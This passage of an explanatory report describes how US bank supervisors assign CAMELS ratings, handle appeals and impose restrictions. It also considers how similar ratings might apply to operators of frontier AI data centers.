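# CAMELS-Style Supervisory Ratings for Frontier Compute Facilities

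## Supervisory ratings and the compute facilities they might cover

A supervisory rating is a grade that a government supervisor gives a firm after inspecting its confidential records. American bank supervisors score each bank on six components (capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk) and give it one composite rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The system is officially named the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System, but most people call it CAMELS, after the initials of the components. A similar grade could in principle cover the companies that run the data centers behind the most advanced AI models, though no government gives them one today.

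### Bank examinations and the scores they produce

A bank examination is an inspection of a bank's finances, controls and compliance with the law. Government examiners look for excessive risks and weak risk management, and they try to find the cause of a problem while the bank can still correct it. During an examination they must have access to all of the bank's records and employees, according to *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC examines banks to help the public trust them with its money and to protect the insurance fund that repays depositors when a bank fails.

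Bank supervisors aim to protect "safety and soundness". Loosely, a bank is safe and sound if its managers run it prudently enough that it is not heading for failure at the expense of its depositors or the insurance fund. Congress never defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", even though a finding of one can lead to orders, fines and, as a last resort, the loss of deposit insurance. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, a federal savings-bank regulator, gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences, if it continued, included abnormal risk or loss. Since 2 November 2026, two of the bank regulators have applied a narrower test (Federal Register, 2026). The conduct must still be imprudent, but it must also have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, be *likely* to do so or to pose a material risk of loss to the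 insurance fund. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) describes this as the term's first binding regulatory definition. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has comparable guidance.

Some commenters on the draft rule objected that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely, and that the test leaves out risks that are improbable but severe. The regulators kept "likely" anyway. Anyone applying the idea of safety and soundness to AI data centers would have to reopen that argument, because the events people worry about there may be improbable in any one year but very damaging when they happen.

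A bank examination ends in a long confidential report, and the score summarizes it for people who will never read it. The rating system's owners explained in a May 2026 Federal Register notice that a single scale lets agencies compare banks, decide which ones need attention and follow the condition of the whole industry. The notice also draws on Bergin and Stiroh (2021), who described three ways ratings have an effect: the bank learns its supervisor's view, a rating can bring legal restrictions, and the prospect of an upgrade or downgrade gives managers a reason to change their behavior. The bank's directors and senior managers learn its scores, but with narrow exceptions they may not disclose them without their regulator's written consent. Depositors, investors and researchers therefore cannot normally check a current rating against the evidence behind it.

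Several agencies assign the ratings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. State supervisors examine both groups too. The National Credit Union Administration covers credit unions. Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) in 1978 to keep these agencies consistent. Its members are the heads or representatives of the four federal agencies, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a representative of the state supervisors.

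The council adopted the uniform rating system on 13 November 1979. On 20 December 1996 it added the sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, and put more emphasis on how banks manage risk. The next comprehensive revision came on 4 December 2026, when the council announced final changes that keep the basic structure but tie the scores more closely to material threats to a bank's finances (FFIEC, 2026). The council can only recommend that its members adopt the changes. Comptroller Jonathan Gould welcomed them the same day and said the OCC expected to issue its own proposal shortly. OCC examiners will keep using the old system until the agency adopts a change, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

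### What a frontier compute facility is

A frontier compute facility is a data center or cluster large enough to train or run the most advanced AI models. The company that runs it, for its own use or for customers, is the compute operator. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defined a similar category, the "frontier AI data center," as one capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Under the new order, data centers qualify for federal financial support by size. They must need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center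 Infrastructure* (2025).

Megawatts are easy to measure, but a threshold in megawatts or chips goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites, has found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest site at that time had the equivalent of about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the largest in late November 2026 had about eighteen times as much capacity. A definition that refers to the state of the art adjusts automatically, but it leaves operators near the threshold unsure whether the rules apply.

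Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a hardware owner or operator. Its November figures for the five largest sites are as follows.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing hardware (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
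| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence. About 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the order of neighboring rows could easily be wrong. The ownership column matters more for supervisory ratings, because the company that guards the building is often not the company that builds the model, and several users can share one site. Amazon and Oracle own sites named after Anthropic and OpenAI, and SpaceXAI owns an older site, Colossus 1, whose listed user is Anthropic.

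A supervisor of such facilities would worry first about customers. Someone might rent enough computing power to build a dangerous model, or a company under sanctions might rent it through a front. The operator guards against these risks by screening customers, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the compute for, both before and during service.

The next concern is theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. Whoever copies them has the core of the model without having paid to train it. The operator controls the doors, networks and machines that a thief would have to get through. The supervisor would also care how quickly the operator notices and reports problems. The longer an intrusion goes undetected, the more time the intruder has to copy files, and an operator that fears for its reputation has a reason not to report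 it.

None of this necessarily shows up in the operator's accounts. Credit agencies already rate some data center companies. Moody's gave WULF Compute, which develops large sites in New York, a first rating of Ba2. Moody's *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* explains that its analysts looked at how durable the company's contracted cash flows were and how well its contracts protected them. A company could do well on both counts while renting machines to a sanctioned buyer. The bank regulators' current test for unsafe practices wouldn't catch this conduct either, because it covers harm to the firm's own finances and to the insurance fund. A rating for compute operators would have to count harm to outsiders as unsafe too.

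### Grades, licenses and discretion

The obvious alternative to grading operators is to license them. Licensing works well for keeping unfit firms out, but much less well for dealing with a licensed firm that has become somewhat careless, because the only penalty is to revoke the license and close the facility. If closure would also stop the work of every customer in the building, a regulator will probably tolerate a lot of carelessness before ordering it. With grades, a supervisor can lower an operator from 2 to 3 while the machines keep running, and respond with more inspections or a limit on growth. But somebody has to decide between a 2 and a 3, often on evidence that reasonable people would read differently. Banking uses both tools. A bank needs a charter to open, and supervisors rate it for as long as it operates.

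In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills considers whether governments should trust officials with that kind of judgment over AI companies. Wills takes the model from banking and reduces it to two elements. Supervisors can obtain nonpublic information by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They also have discretion over how to respond, whether by giving informal advice, requiring changes or delaying a product launch. For AI, Wills would start with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would at first collect reports and spread good practice. They would delay deployments or order modifications if they found serious risks, and revoke licenses only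 in extreme cases.

The argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would be right for frontier AI, so detailed rules written now would probably age badly, whereas officials with access can learn as they go and tighten or relax their demands. Wills acknowledges the drawbacks. Discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and companies may not know how to comply. Officials may defer to an industry that could pay them far more than the government does, or they may obstruct useful work. The supervisor's remit may gradually expand. An agency that holds the secrets of every leading developer is also an attractive target for hackers. Wills judges that none of these problems is serious enough to defeat the idea, but mostly offers careful design and good hiring as the answer.

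The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a stricter test than the post. Under that test, supervision is justified only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

Michael Bennett, in a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills and argues that supervision of frontier AI companies should also be continuous and dedicated. Continuous supervision involves frequent reports, automated monitoring, unscheduled questions and regular meetings, as well as occasional deep investigations. It is dedicated if a team stays with one company long enough to understand it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett argues for this approach because companies learn to game predictable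 reports, AI companies are hard for outsiders to understand, and danger can build up between scheduled inspections, particularly when developers use unreleased models internally. Such supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents are very harmful and there are few firms. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier.

Bennett concedes that close contact worsens one of Wills's worries, since officials who spend years with a company can come to see things its way. Bennett takes several remedies from Wills, including moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examining one issue across several companies at once. Rotation loses some of the firm-specific knowledge that dedicated teams exist to build. Supervisors also depend on the company to select and organize much of what they see.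 Bennett replies that any other kind of regulator would see even less, which is a fair comparison but does not show that supervisors would see enough.

### From developers to compute operators

Wills and Bennett both write about companies that develop models. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to rate compute operators on a scale like the one used for banks. The closest work either grades other companies or assigns duties to compute operators without grading them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the written safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, whose median score for risk governance was 20%. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI in use, cites one paper on a scheme for compute providers to check their customers and another on those providers as intermediaries in AI regulation.

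Moving supervision from the developer to the operator changes what examiners inspect. An examiner at a developer would want test results and safety documentation for the models. An examiner at an operator would want customer files, access logs, guard rosters and incident records. More of this evidence is physical, which affects whether inspectors need to be stationed on site, a question Bennett treats as minor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, but Bennett thinks AI companies could mostly do without them because AI supervision, like financial supervision, can be done largely at a distance. Data centers are more like power plants in this respect, because it is hard to check remotely who can physically reach the servers.

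Wills's strict test is also harder to pass. Ordinary rules would cover some of an operator's duties, such as reporting a break-in within a set number of hours or refusing any customer on the sanctions list. A regulator can enforce those rules with audits and fines, without a grade. The case for judgment is stronger where a company can follow every written procedure and still be easily fooled, for example by a customer hiding behind layers of shell companies or an employee with legitimate access who intends to steal.

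Confidentiality also becomes more delicate. A bank examiner reads the bank's files on its borrowers, and a compute examiner would come across traces of what rival AI developers are doing on rented machines. That would make the supervisor an even better target for the hackers Wills worries about. Where the operator is also the developer, as Meta can be at its own site, screening customers matters little compared with securing the model weights, so the rating components could not be weighted the same way for every firm.

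Epoch AI covers 99 sites, some of them abroad, and a team of 15 for each would require nearly 1,500 people. The Federal Reserve had 120 to 160 for the eight largest companies it supervised in 2014. Assigning teams to operators instead of sites would reduce the total, because a few companies own many of the sites. It would also match banking, where the composite rating applies to the whole bank. But thieves break into individual buildings and networks, and a single rating for an operator with one well-guarded flagship and one neglected older site would not accurately describe either.

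## How examiners assign component and composite ratings

A bank can hold plenty of capital and still lend badly, so examiners score six areas separately before they settle on a composite rating. They examine most banks on a regular cycle. At the largest banks, teams work all year and update the ratings as individual reviews finish, but they use the same kinds of evidence.

### From quarterly data to the final report

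Examiners begin reviewing a bank before they visit it. Every insured bank files a quarterly Call Report, a standard set of accounts that shows its loans, deposits, late payments, income and capital. The FFIEC uses these accounts to produce a performance report that compares each bank's ratios with those of similar banks. If a bank's commercial property loans are growing by 30% a year while its peers' are growing by 5%, the examiner in charge knows where to look first. Compute operators file nothing comparable on customer screening or site security, so a supervisor would have to create this stage.

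Examiners then request documents, typically board minutes, internal audit reports, lending policies, the budget, cash forecasts, the bank's own list of troubled borrowers and a data file of its loans. They also need to see original records and question people directly, partly because the bank's staff prepare nearly all of the requested material. This work is still usually called the on-site stage, although examiners now do some of it remotely.

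A large part of the work is reading loan files. Examiners rarely have time for every loan, so they take a sample. They usually choose the largest loans, loans with late payments, loans to the bank's own directors and some from any category that is growing fast. For each loan they read the borrower's accounts, the valuation of the collateral and the payment history. If repayment is in real doubt, they classify the loan as substandard, doubtful or loss, the three "adversely classified" categories.

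Examiners then compare the classified total with the money available to absorb losses. A bank with $12 million of classified loans and $60 million of core capital and loss allowances has a ratio of 20%. Examiners have no official cut-off for converting that ratio into a score. They also can't simply scale up the results to the whole portfolio, because they deliberately picked suspicious loans. The sample is more useful as a test of the bank's own grading. If the bank had already marked the same loans as troubled, examiners can trust its figures more for the loans they did not read.

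Examiners discuss problems with managers as they find them and put the serious ones in writing. A matter requiring attention is a written finding that the supervisor expects the bank to correct. It is less severe than a formal enforcement action. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as a move away from criticizing process and documentation. An examiner who finds an outdated manual, but no money at risk, now has less basis for a written warning. This spares banks some pointless paperwork, but an outdated manual is sometimes the first sign that staff have stopped operating a control.

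The examiners responsible for each area propose its component score, and the examiner in charge proposes the composite. Senior staff then review the draft to check that the evidence supports each score and that banks in similar condition get similar ratings, because some examiners grade more harshly than others. Managers usually hear the likely results at a closing meeting, but the scores can still change. The agency then sends the bank the final report, which gives the directors and senior managers the composite and all six component ratings. A bank that disagrees can appeal.

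### Which definitions apply today

OCC examiners are still using the 1996 definitions and will do so until the agency adopts the FFIEC's December revision. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not appear to have adopted the revision by 5 December 2026, so their examiners presumably use the 1996 definitions too.

The same is probably true for credit unions. In *Chairman Kyle Hauptman's Statement on FFIEC's Proposed Revisions CAMELS Rating System*, the chairman of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supported the May draft of the revision, but that doesn't mean the NCUA has adopted it. The agencies do not always act at the same time. The NCUA added the sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, only in 2022, more than 25 years after the council recommended it.

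### What the six components measure

The council's May draft, published in the Federal Register, lists the evidence for each component. Most of it is evidence that examiners already use.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To rate capital adequacy, examiners judge whether a bank has enough capital for the risks it takes, so a bank that exceeds the legal minimum can still get a 3. They look at the amount and quality of the capital, the bad loans it may have to cover, commitments not on the balance sheet, dividends, and whether a parent company or outside investors could provide more.

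The asset quality rating mostly reflects whether borrowers will repay. Examiners rely largely on the loan sample, but they also consider the trend in late payments, the size of the loss allowances, and any heavy exposure to one borrower or industry. They also judge how the bank makes lending decisions, so a bank whose borrowers all pay on time can still score badly if it lends without properly checking their income.

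The management score covers the board as well as the executives. Examiners consider how well both groups oversee the bank, whether audits and internal controls work, whether managers get accurate information in time to act on it, and whether the bank obeys the law. They also look for self-dealing, excessive pay and boards that one person dominates. The May draft dropped four factors from the 1996 list: management's depth and succession plans, its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, its willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs, and the bank's overall performance and risk profile, which the other ratings already cover.

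Under a new threshold in the draft, weak risk management would generally justify a management score of 3 or worse only if it resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. Unreliable financial reports, a failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of law could still justify a 3 without such risk. The council did not define the term, and banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that the ambiguity would cause trouble later, according to *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026). Without a definition, examiners may argue about whether a risk is material instead of whether a control is weak.

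For earnings, examiners consider where this year's profit came from and whether it will last, as well as its size. A one-time gain from selling the headquarters counts for less than steady interest income. Examiners also check funding costs, other expenses, the quality of the bank's forecasts, and whether profits are large enough to build capital and cover expected loan losses. Flat or slightly declining earnings can still merit a 2 if they meet those needs.

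Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. A bank with valuable assets can run out of cash if it can't sell them or borrow against them quickly enough.

Sensitivity to market risk concerns losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and the prices of financial instruments. At many banks the main danger is having to pay depositors more than existing loans earn. A bank that has made long-term loans at 4% and then has to pay depositors 5% loses money on every dollar it funds this way. Examiners review the bank's estimates of how rate changes would affect its income and the economic value of its assets and debts. They also look at embedded options, such as a homeowner's right to repay a mortgage early when rates fall.

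The components overlap. A surge in bad loans lowers asset quality, but it also weakens earnings, because the bank must set money aside for losses, and it may reduce capital. An examiner who sees three poor scores has to work out whether the bank has three problems or one. In May, the council asked whether its changes to the management component would adequately limit the use of a single finding in several ratings.

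Under the 1996 text, examiners may consider factors beyond those listed. The May draft would have allowed unlisted factors only where exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices made them critical to the assessment, and examiners would have had to document and explain their use. This would have given banks more certainty about the grounds for a score, but made it slightly harder for examiners to count a new kind of danger, at least until they could show that it was critical.

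### Liquidity from 1 to 5

Under the liquidity definitions, for example, examiners grade a bank on how easily and at what price it can get money, and on how well its staff plan for a shortage. In the May draft, they assess this planning largely through cash flow forecasts and contingency funding plans, which set out where the bank would get money in a crisis.

A bank rated 1 for liquidity has strong liquidity and effective planning, with at most minor weaknesses in that planning. It can reliably obtain enough money on favorable terms for its present, expected and emergency needs. Such a bank might get most of its funds from thousands of household deposits, hold a large stock of government bonds and regularly test its emergency credit line.

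A bank rated 2 still has access to enough money, but on "reasonable" rather than favorable terms, and its planning may have modest weaknesses. The imaginary bank might now rely somewhat more on expensive deposits and use a cash forecast that omits a few unlikely events. It should still be able to meet its needs in an emergency.

The line between 2 and 3 is more important. A bank can receive a 3 either because it lacks ready access to money on reasonable terms or because its planning has significant weaknesses. Suppose a few large companies now provide a third of the bank's deposits and nobody has checked whether the emergency credit line works. Even if the bank has had no trouble paying anyone so far, an examiner could justify a 3 because its plan for a sudden withdrawal is inadequate.

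A bank gets a 4 when it may be unable to obtain enough money on reasonable terms. Lenders may be cutting its credit lines or asking for more collateral than it has. Under the May draft, seriously deficient planning can also support a 4. A bank gets a 5 when its lack of liquidity threatens its survival and it needs immediate outside financial help to pay debts coming due. The draft removed planning from the definition of a 5, so a bank with ample cash could not get a 5 because of a terrible contingency plan.

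These definitions contain no numbers. Examiners can consult many ratios, but none marks the point where terms stop being reasonable or a modest weakness becomes significant. The same cash forecast may also deserve different scores at different banks, because examiners have to take a bank's size, complexity and risks into account for every component. A simple spreadsheet could be adequate for a small farm lender with steady deposits but inadequate for a bank that borrows overnight in several currencies.

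### From six scores to one

The composite rating is a judgment about the whole bank, not an average of the component ratings. Examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank's condition and risks. Liquidity might matter most at a bank whose depositors could withdraw their money at short notice, and asset quality at one with stable deposits and a large portfolio of speculative property loans. At a bank that mainly manages trusts, a separate trust examination may provide some of the most important evidence.

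The definitions do restrict the examiner's choice. The May draft sets out the five composites as follows.

| Composite | Financial performance | Risk management | Guide limit on components | What supervisors expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | Minor weaknesses | Generally all 1 or 2 | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Satisfactory | Moderate weaknesses that generally do not create material financial risk | Generally none worse than 3 | Informal, limited response |
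| 3 | Less than satisfactory, unless the rating rests on risk management | Inadequate practices that create material financial risk, unless the rating rests on performance | Generally none worse than 4 | More than normal supervision; failure unlikely |
| 4 | Deficient | Any weaknesses are severe to critically deficient | None | Usually formal enforcement; failure a distinct possibility |
| 5 | Critically deficient | Not described | None | Immediate outside help; failure highly probable |

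The 1996 text has the same guide limits but puts more emphasis on how a bank is run. A composite 3, for example, can describe a bank with moderate to severe weaknesses whose managers may be unable or unwilling to fix them in time. It also includes an instruction to give management "special consideration," which the May draft deleted. Under the draft, weak risk management could justify a 4 or 5 only if the bank's finances were visibly deteriorating or it faced material financial risk.

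The word "generally" makes the guide limits softer than a capping rule, which would rule out a composite of 2 for any bank with a component of 4. The limits restrict how good a composite can be when a component is bad, but no similar limit restricts how poor it can be when the components are good. In that case, examiners must rely on the broader principle that the composite should bear a close relationship to the component scores. The agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that composite and component ratings generally moved together, although the strength of the relationship varied considerably over time.

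The May draft would also narrow the role of specialty reviews, which cover subjects such as consumer protection, money laundering and information systems. Their findings would affect the ratings only if they influenced the bank's overall financial condition, posed material financial risk or showed significant violations of law. A serious weakness in computer security might therefore leave a profitable bank's composite rating unchanged. A rating for compute operators would have to count harm to outsiders, so it could not use the same test.

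### A bank with two 3s

Suppose an examiner gives a bank these scores: capital adequacy 2, asset quality 3, management 2, earnings 3, liquidity 2 and sensitivity to market risk 2. The average is 2.33, which rounds to 2, but the examiner can't use the average to justify a composite of 2.

A bank with four satisfactory component scores and two slightly weak ones effectively cannot receive a composite of 1, because banks in that group generally have only 1s and 2s. A 2 is possible because no component is worse than 3, and a 3 is possible because none is worse than 4. The guide limits do not formally exclude a 4 or a 5, but the definitions do, because the bank's financial performance is not deficient.

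Under the May draft, the examiner can justify a composite rating of 2 by arguing that the bank's overall performance is satisfactory despite the two weak areas and that any flaws in risk management are moderate. For a 3, the examiner must argue that overall performance is less than satisfactory or that inadequate risk management has created material financial risk. The second argument would be difficult here because a management score of 2 means that the bank generally controls its material financial risks adequately. An examiner who made that argument would have to explain the contradiction or lower the management score.

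The facts behind the scores could lead to either result. In one hypothetical case, a small local bank lent too much to one hotel developer, who stopped paying. Setting aside money for the loss wiped out most of the bank's profit for the year, so the same loan lowered both asset quality and earnings to 3. A composite of 2 seems right because the bank has enough capital to cover the loss, its other borrowers are paying, and it has stopped making loans of that size.

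A much larger hypothetical bank has the same six scores. Late payments are rising in several types of loan, and profits have fallen for three years because the bank has to keep paying more for deposits. Capital is still satisfactory, but the bank can no longer add to it from profits. Here the two 3s reflect separate problems, and both are likely to weaken capital if they continue. An examiner could reasonably choose a composite of 3, and a reviewer would probably ask whether management still deserves its 2.

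Most real cases are less clear. The developer might be the first of several to fail, or the larger bank might already have a convincing plan to reduce its costs. Two careful examiners could then disagree, and a reviewer would learn more from their written explanations than from their scores. In May the council asked whether examiners should have to provide additional justification when a single component determines the composite. This would help a reviewer find the decisive step in the argument, but would not establish whether that step was right.

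### Why the ratings are secret

Ratings are confidential mainly because publishing them could cause a run. If a bank published a composite of 4, depositors might withdraw their money immediately, and a bank that could have recovered might fail because of the announcement. Managers are also more likely to discuss a suspicious loan with an examiner if the conversation will stay private. Examination files also contain private information about borrowers, although an agency could publish a score without publishing the file.

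For compute operators there would be a further reason. A published score of 4 for security would help thieves choose a target.

Because CAMELS ratings are confidential, outsiders cannot check the supervisors' work. A bank that suspects unfair treatment can't compare its scores with a competitor's. When the agencies cite their own analysis of 25 years of ratings to support a revision, outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the records.

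Outsiders sometimes see the ratings of a bank that has failed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, along with ratings and letters from past examinations. But failed banks are a poor sample for judging the system, because they don't show how many other banks with the same scores survived, or how many avoided failure because a supervisor intervened early.

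The rated bank does not see the full record either, even when it appeals. In the Federal Reserve's *Internal Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Determinations* (2020), the Board rejected a request to give appealing banks the record because it often includes large quantities of confidential work papers. The appeal panel must instead identify precisely what it relied on and, if the bank asks, provide that information as far as the law permits.

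### How a bank can appeal

In 1994 Congress required the federal bank regulators and the NCUA to set up independent internal appeals. Independence here means only that the person who reviews a decision must not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made it. Agencies must also decide appeals quickly and protect banks from retaliation by examiners. Their procedures still differ considerably, and two agencies reopened theirs in 2025 and 2026.

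The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) describes the guidance from 2013 that the agency still uses. A bank can challenge ratings, matters requiring attention and other final conclusions, but not preliminary ones or a decision to begin formal enforcement. It has 60 days to appeal, either to the deputy comptroller whose division made the decision or directly to the agency's ombudsman, who reports to the Comptroller. A decision normally follows within 45 days. If the deputy comptroller rules against it, the bank has another 15 days to appeal to the ombudsman. The examiners' decision usually stays in force during the appeal.

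In February 2026 the OCC proposed replacing this process. Banks could still go first to a deputy comptroller, but a three-member appeals board would take over from the ombudsman. According to Davis Polk's *Supervisory appeals OCC proposed rule vs FDIC guidelines*, the board would consist of the OCC's chief national bank examiner and two people from outside the agency, whom the Comptroller would appoint for a single one-year term. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-2* (2026) also proposes a *de novo* standard, under which reviewers decide the question from scratch. The OCC does not appear to have finalized the plan, so the 2013 process still applies.

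The FDIC's Office of Supervisory Appeals opened on 4 August 2026, replacing a committee of board members and senior officials (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*). The agency had created a similar office in 2021 but abolished it in 2022, before it had considered any appeals.

A bank first asks the director of the relevant FDIC division to reconsider, and can then appeal to a three-member panel. Under the guidelines that the FDIC (2026) adopted in January, at least one member must have experience in bank supervision or examination, and at least one must have worked in the industry. Current FDIC employees cannot serve. The FDIC declined to require a three-year wait for its former examiners, saying this would make the panels harder to staff.

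The panel has limited discretion. The FDIC's 2025 proposal, which it adopted with some changes, placed the burden of proof on the bank. It also limited the review to the facts as they stood when examiners made their decision, so a bank could not win by fixing the problem afterward. The panel had to follow existing FDIC policy, and one commenter objected that it might therefore be unable to help a bank when the policy was outdated.

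The Federal Reserve has had a two-stage appeals process since April 2020. First, three people with no connection to the regional Reserve Bank that made the decision consider the matter afresh. They are normally employees of other Reserve Banks, and they must meet the appealing bank if it asks. A second panel, drawn mainly from the staff of the Board in Washington, then considers only whether the first panel's decision was reasonable and supported by enough evidence. The Federal Reserve publishes the final decision with confidential details removed, or a summary if removing them would not hide the bank's identity. This gives other banks some idea of which arguments succeed.

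Credit unions have a separate appeals process under the NCUA's *Supervisory Review Committee Procedures for Appealing Material Supervisory Determinations* (2017), which took effect in January 2018. They can appeal to an independent panel within the agency and, in some cases, then to the NCUA Board.

Few banks supervised by the OCC use these rights. It supervised 1,040 institutions in 2024, and its ombudsman received 11 appeals. The OCC reports that the ombudsman upheld 10 and split one between the bank and its supervisors, which apparently means that the examiners' decision stood in the 10. Perhaps examiners were right in nearly every disputed case, or had already settled the ones where they were wrong. The OCC worries that banks may doubt they will get a fair hearing or fear damaging their relationship with their examiners. The ombudsman asks each bank that appealed about retaliation, 60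 days after the decision and again 60 days after the bank's next examination is complete. This misses any bank that was too worried to appeal.

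## How ratings change examinations and restrict a bank

A bank's ratings help determine how soon examiners return, which businesses its parent company can enter, whom it can put in charge, how easily it can borrow from the Federal Reserve and how much it pays for deposit insurance. For a bank in reasonable health, the downgrade from 2 to 3 usually matters most. Some consequences follow automatically from the rating, and officials decide the others case by case.

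### How often examiners return

In 1991 Congress required federal supervisors, under section 10(d) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, to conduct a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. A sufficiently thorough state examination can replace the federal one in alternate periods.

Smaller banks in good condition can go 18 months between examinations. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act raised the asset limit for these banks from $3 billion to $6 billion, and the agencies updated their regulations to match in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The agencies used an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, before the public comment period ended.

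Besides meeting the size condition, the bank must be well capitalized, meaning that its capital ratios exceed a set of legal thresholds. It must have received a 1 or 2 for management and a composite rating of 1 or 2 at its latest examination. It must not be subject to a formal enforcement order or proceeding. Finally, no one can have acquired control of it during the previous 12 months if a full examination would otherwise have been due in that time.

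A bank that fails any of these tests goes back to the 12-month limit. Even if a bank passes them all, supervisors can examine it before the 18 months are up whenever they see a reason. The tests use only two of the bank's seven scores, the management score and the composite, so a bank with a 3 for liquidity can keep the longer cycle if those two are both 2.

Over six years, the longer cycle means four examinations instead of six, which saves time for the bank and its supervisor but lets ratings become more outdated. The agencies still monitor banks remotely between visits, but quarterly accounts won't show that a lending officer has stopped checking borrowers' incomes. Eighteen months would be a very long gap for a compute operator, because at the recent rate of growth, the largest site would have nearly six times as much computing capacity by the second visit.

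The Federal Reserve conducts year-round examinations of institutions with at least $100 billion in assets, so a poor rating changes what examiners look at more than how often they visit.

### A ladder of restrictions

The restrictions come from several laws that Congress passed at different times, so they do not form a single official scale. The list below puts them in rough order of severity.

| Consequence | Usual trigger | Legal source | How it takes effect |
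|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of "well managed" status | Composite or management rating of 3 or worse | Bank Holding Company Act, sections 2(o)(9), 4(l) and 4(m) | Automatically |
| Slower applications | Composite of 3 or worse, or loss of "well managed" status | Agency regulations on applications | Fast track ends automatically; refusal is usually a judgment |
| Informal agreement | Often a composite of 3 | General supervisory powers | At the supervisor's discretion |
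| Formal enforcement order | Often a composite of 4 or 5 | Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 8 | At the supervisor's discretion, on legal grounds |
| "Troubled condition" | Composite of 4 or 5, or certain formal orders | Federal Deposit Insurance Act, sections 18(k) and 32 | Automatically, though supervisors can also designate a bank |
| Loss of ordinary central bank credit | Usually a composite of 4 or 5 | Federal Reserve's Regulation A | By judgment, following guidelines |

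Supervisors can skip milder enforcement steps. If examiners find a serious fraud, for example, they can seek a formal order without trying an informal agreement first.

### What a parent company loses

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a bank is "well managed" if its composite rating is 1 or 2 and its management rating is at least satisfactory. This status matters mainly to the bank's parent company, which can elect to become a financial holding company if it and every bank it controls are well managed and well capitalized. It can then enter businesses closed to other bank owners, such as underwriting and dealing in securities, and buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first.

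A single bank with a 3 for management can therefore restrict a whole group. Once the Federal Reserve notifies the parent that it no longer qualifies, the parent has 45 days to sign an agreement to correct the problem. Until the problem is corrected, the parent needs permission to start a new financial activity or to buy a company under its wider powers. If the problem remains after 180 days, the Federal Reserve can require the parent to sell its banks or give up the additional businesses.

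That last threat seems remote. When the Federal Reserve changed its rating for large firms in 2025, one commenter pointed out that it had never revoked a company's financial holding status. The Federal Reserve correctly replied in its final notice that losing "well managed" status has other effects, but it did not offer a counterexample. In practice, a company that loses "well managed" status keeps its existing businesses and finds it harder to add new ones.

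Applications also take longer when a bank has a weaker rating. The Federal Reserve has a faster procedure for some acquisitions by well-run companies. The OCC and the FDIC have similar procedures for branch applications and certain mergers, open to banks that have a composite rating of 1 or 2 and meet other conditions. A bank rated 3 must use the ordinary procedure, which involves more questions and a less predictable wait.

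Most of these applications can still succeed. Officials must consider factors set by statute, including the applicant's financial and managerial resources. But a supervisor who has just given management a 3 will find it awkward to conclude that the same managers are ready to run a larger bank, and applicants often withdraw when they expect a denial. In a few cases, officials have no discretion. For example, a holding company must be well capitalized and well managed to buy a bank outside its home state.

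### Informal agreements and formal orders

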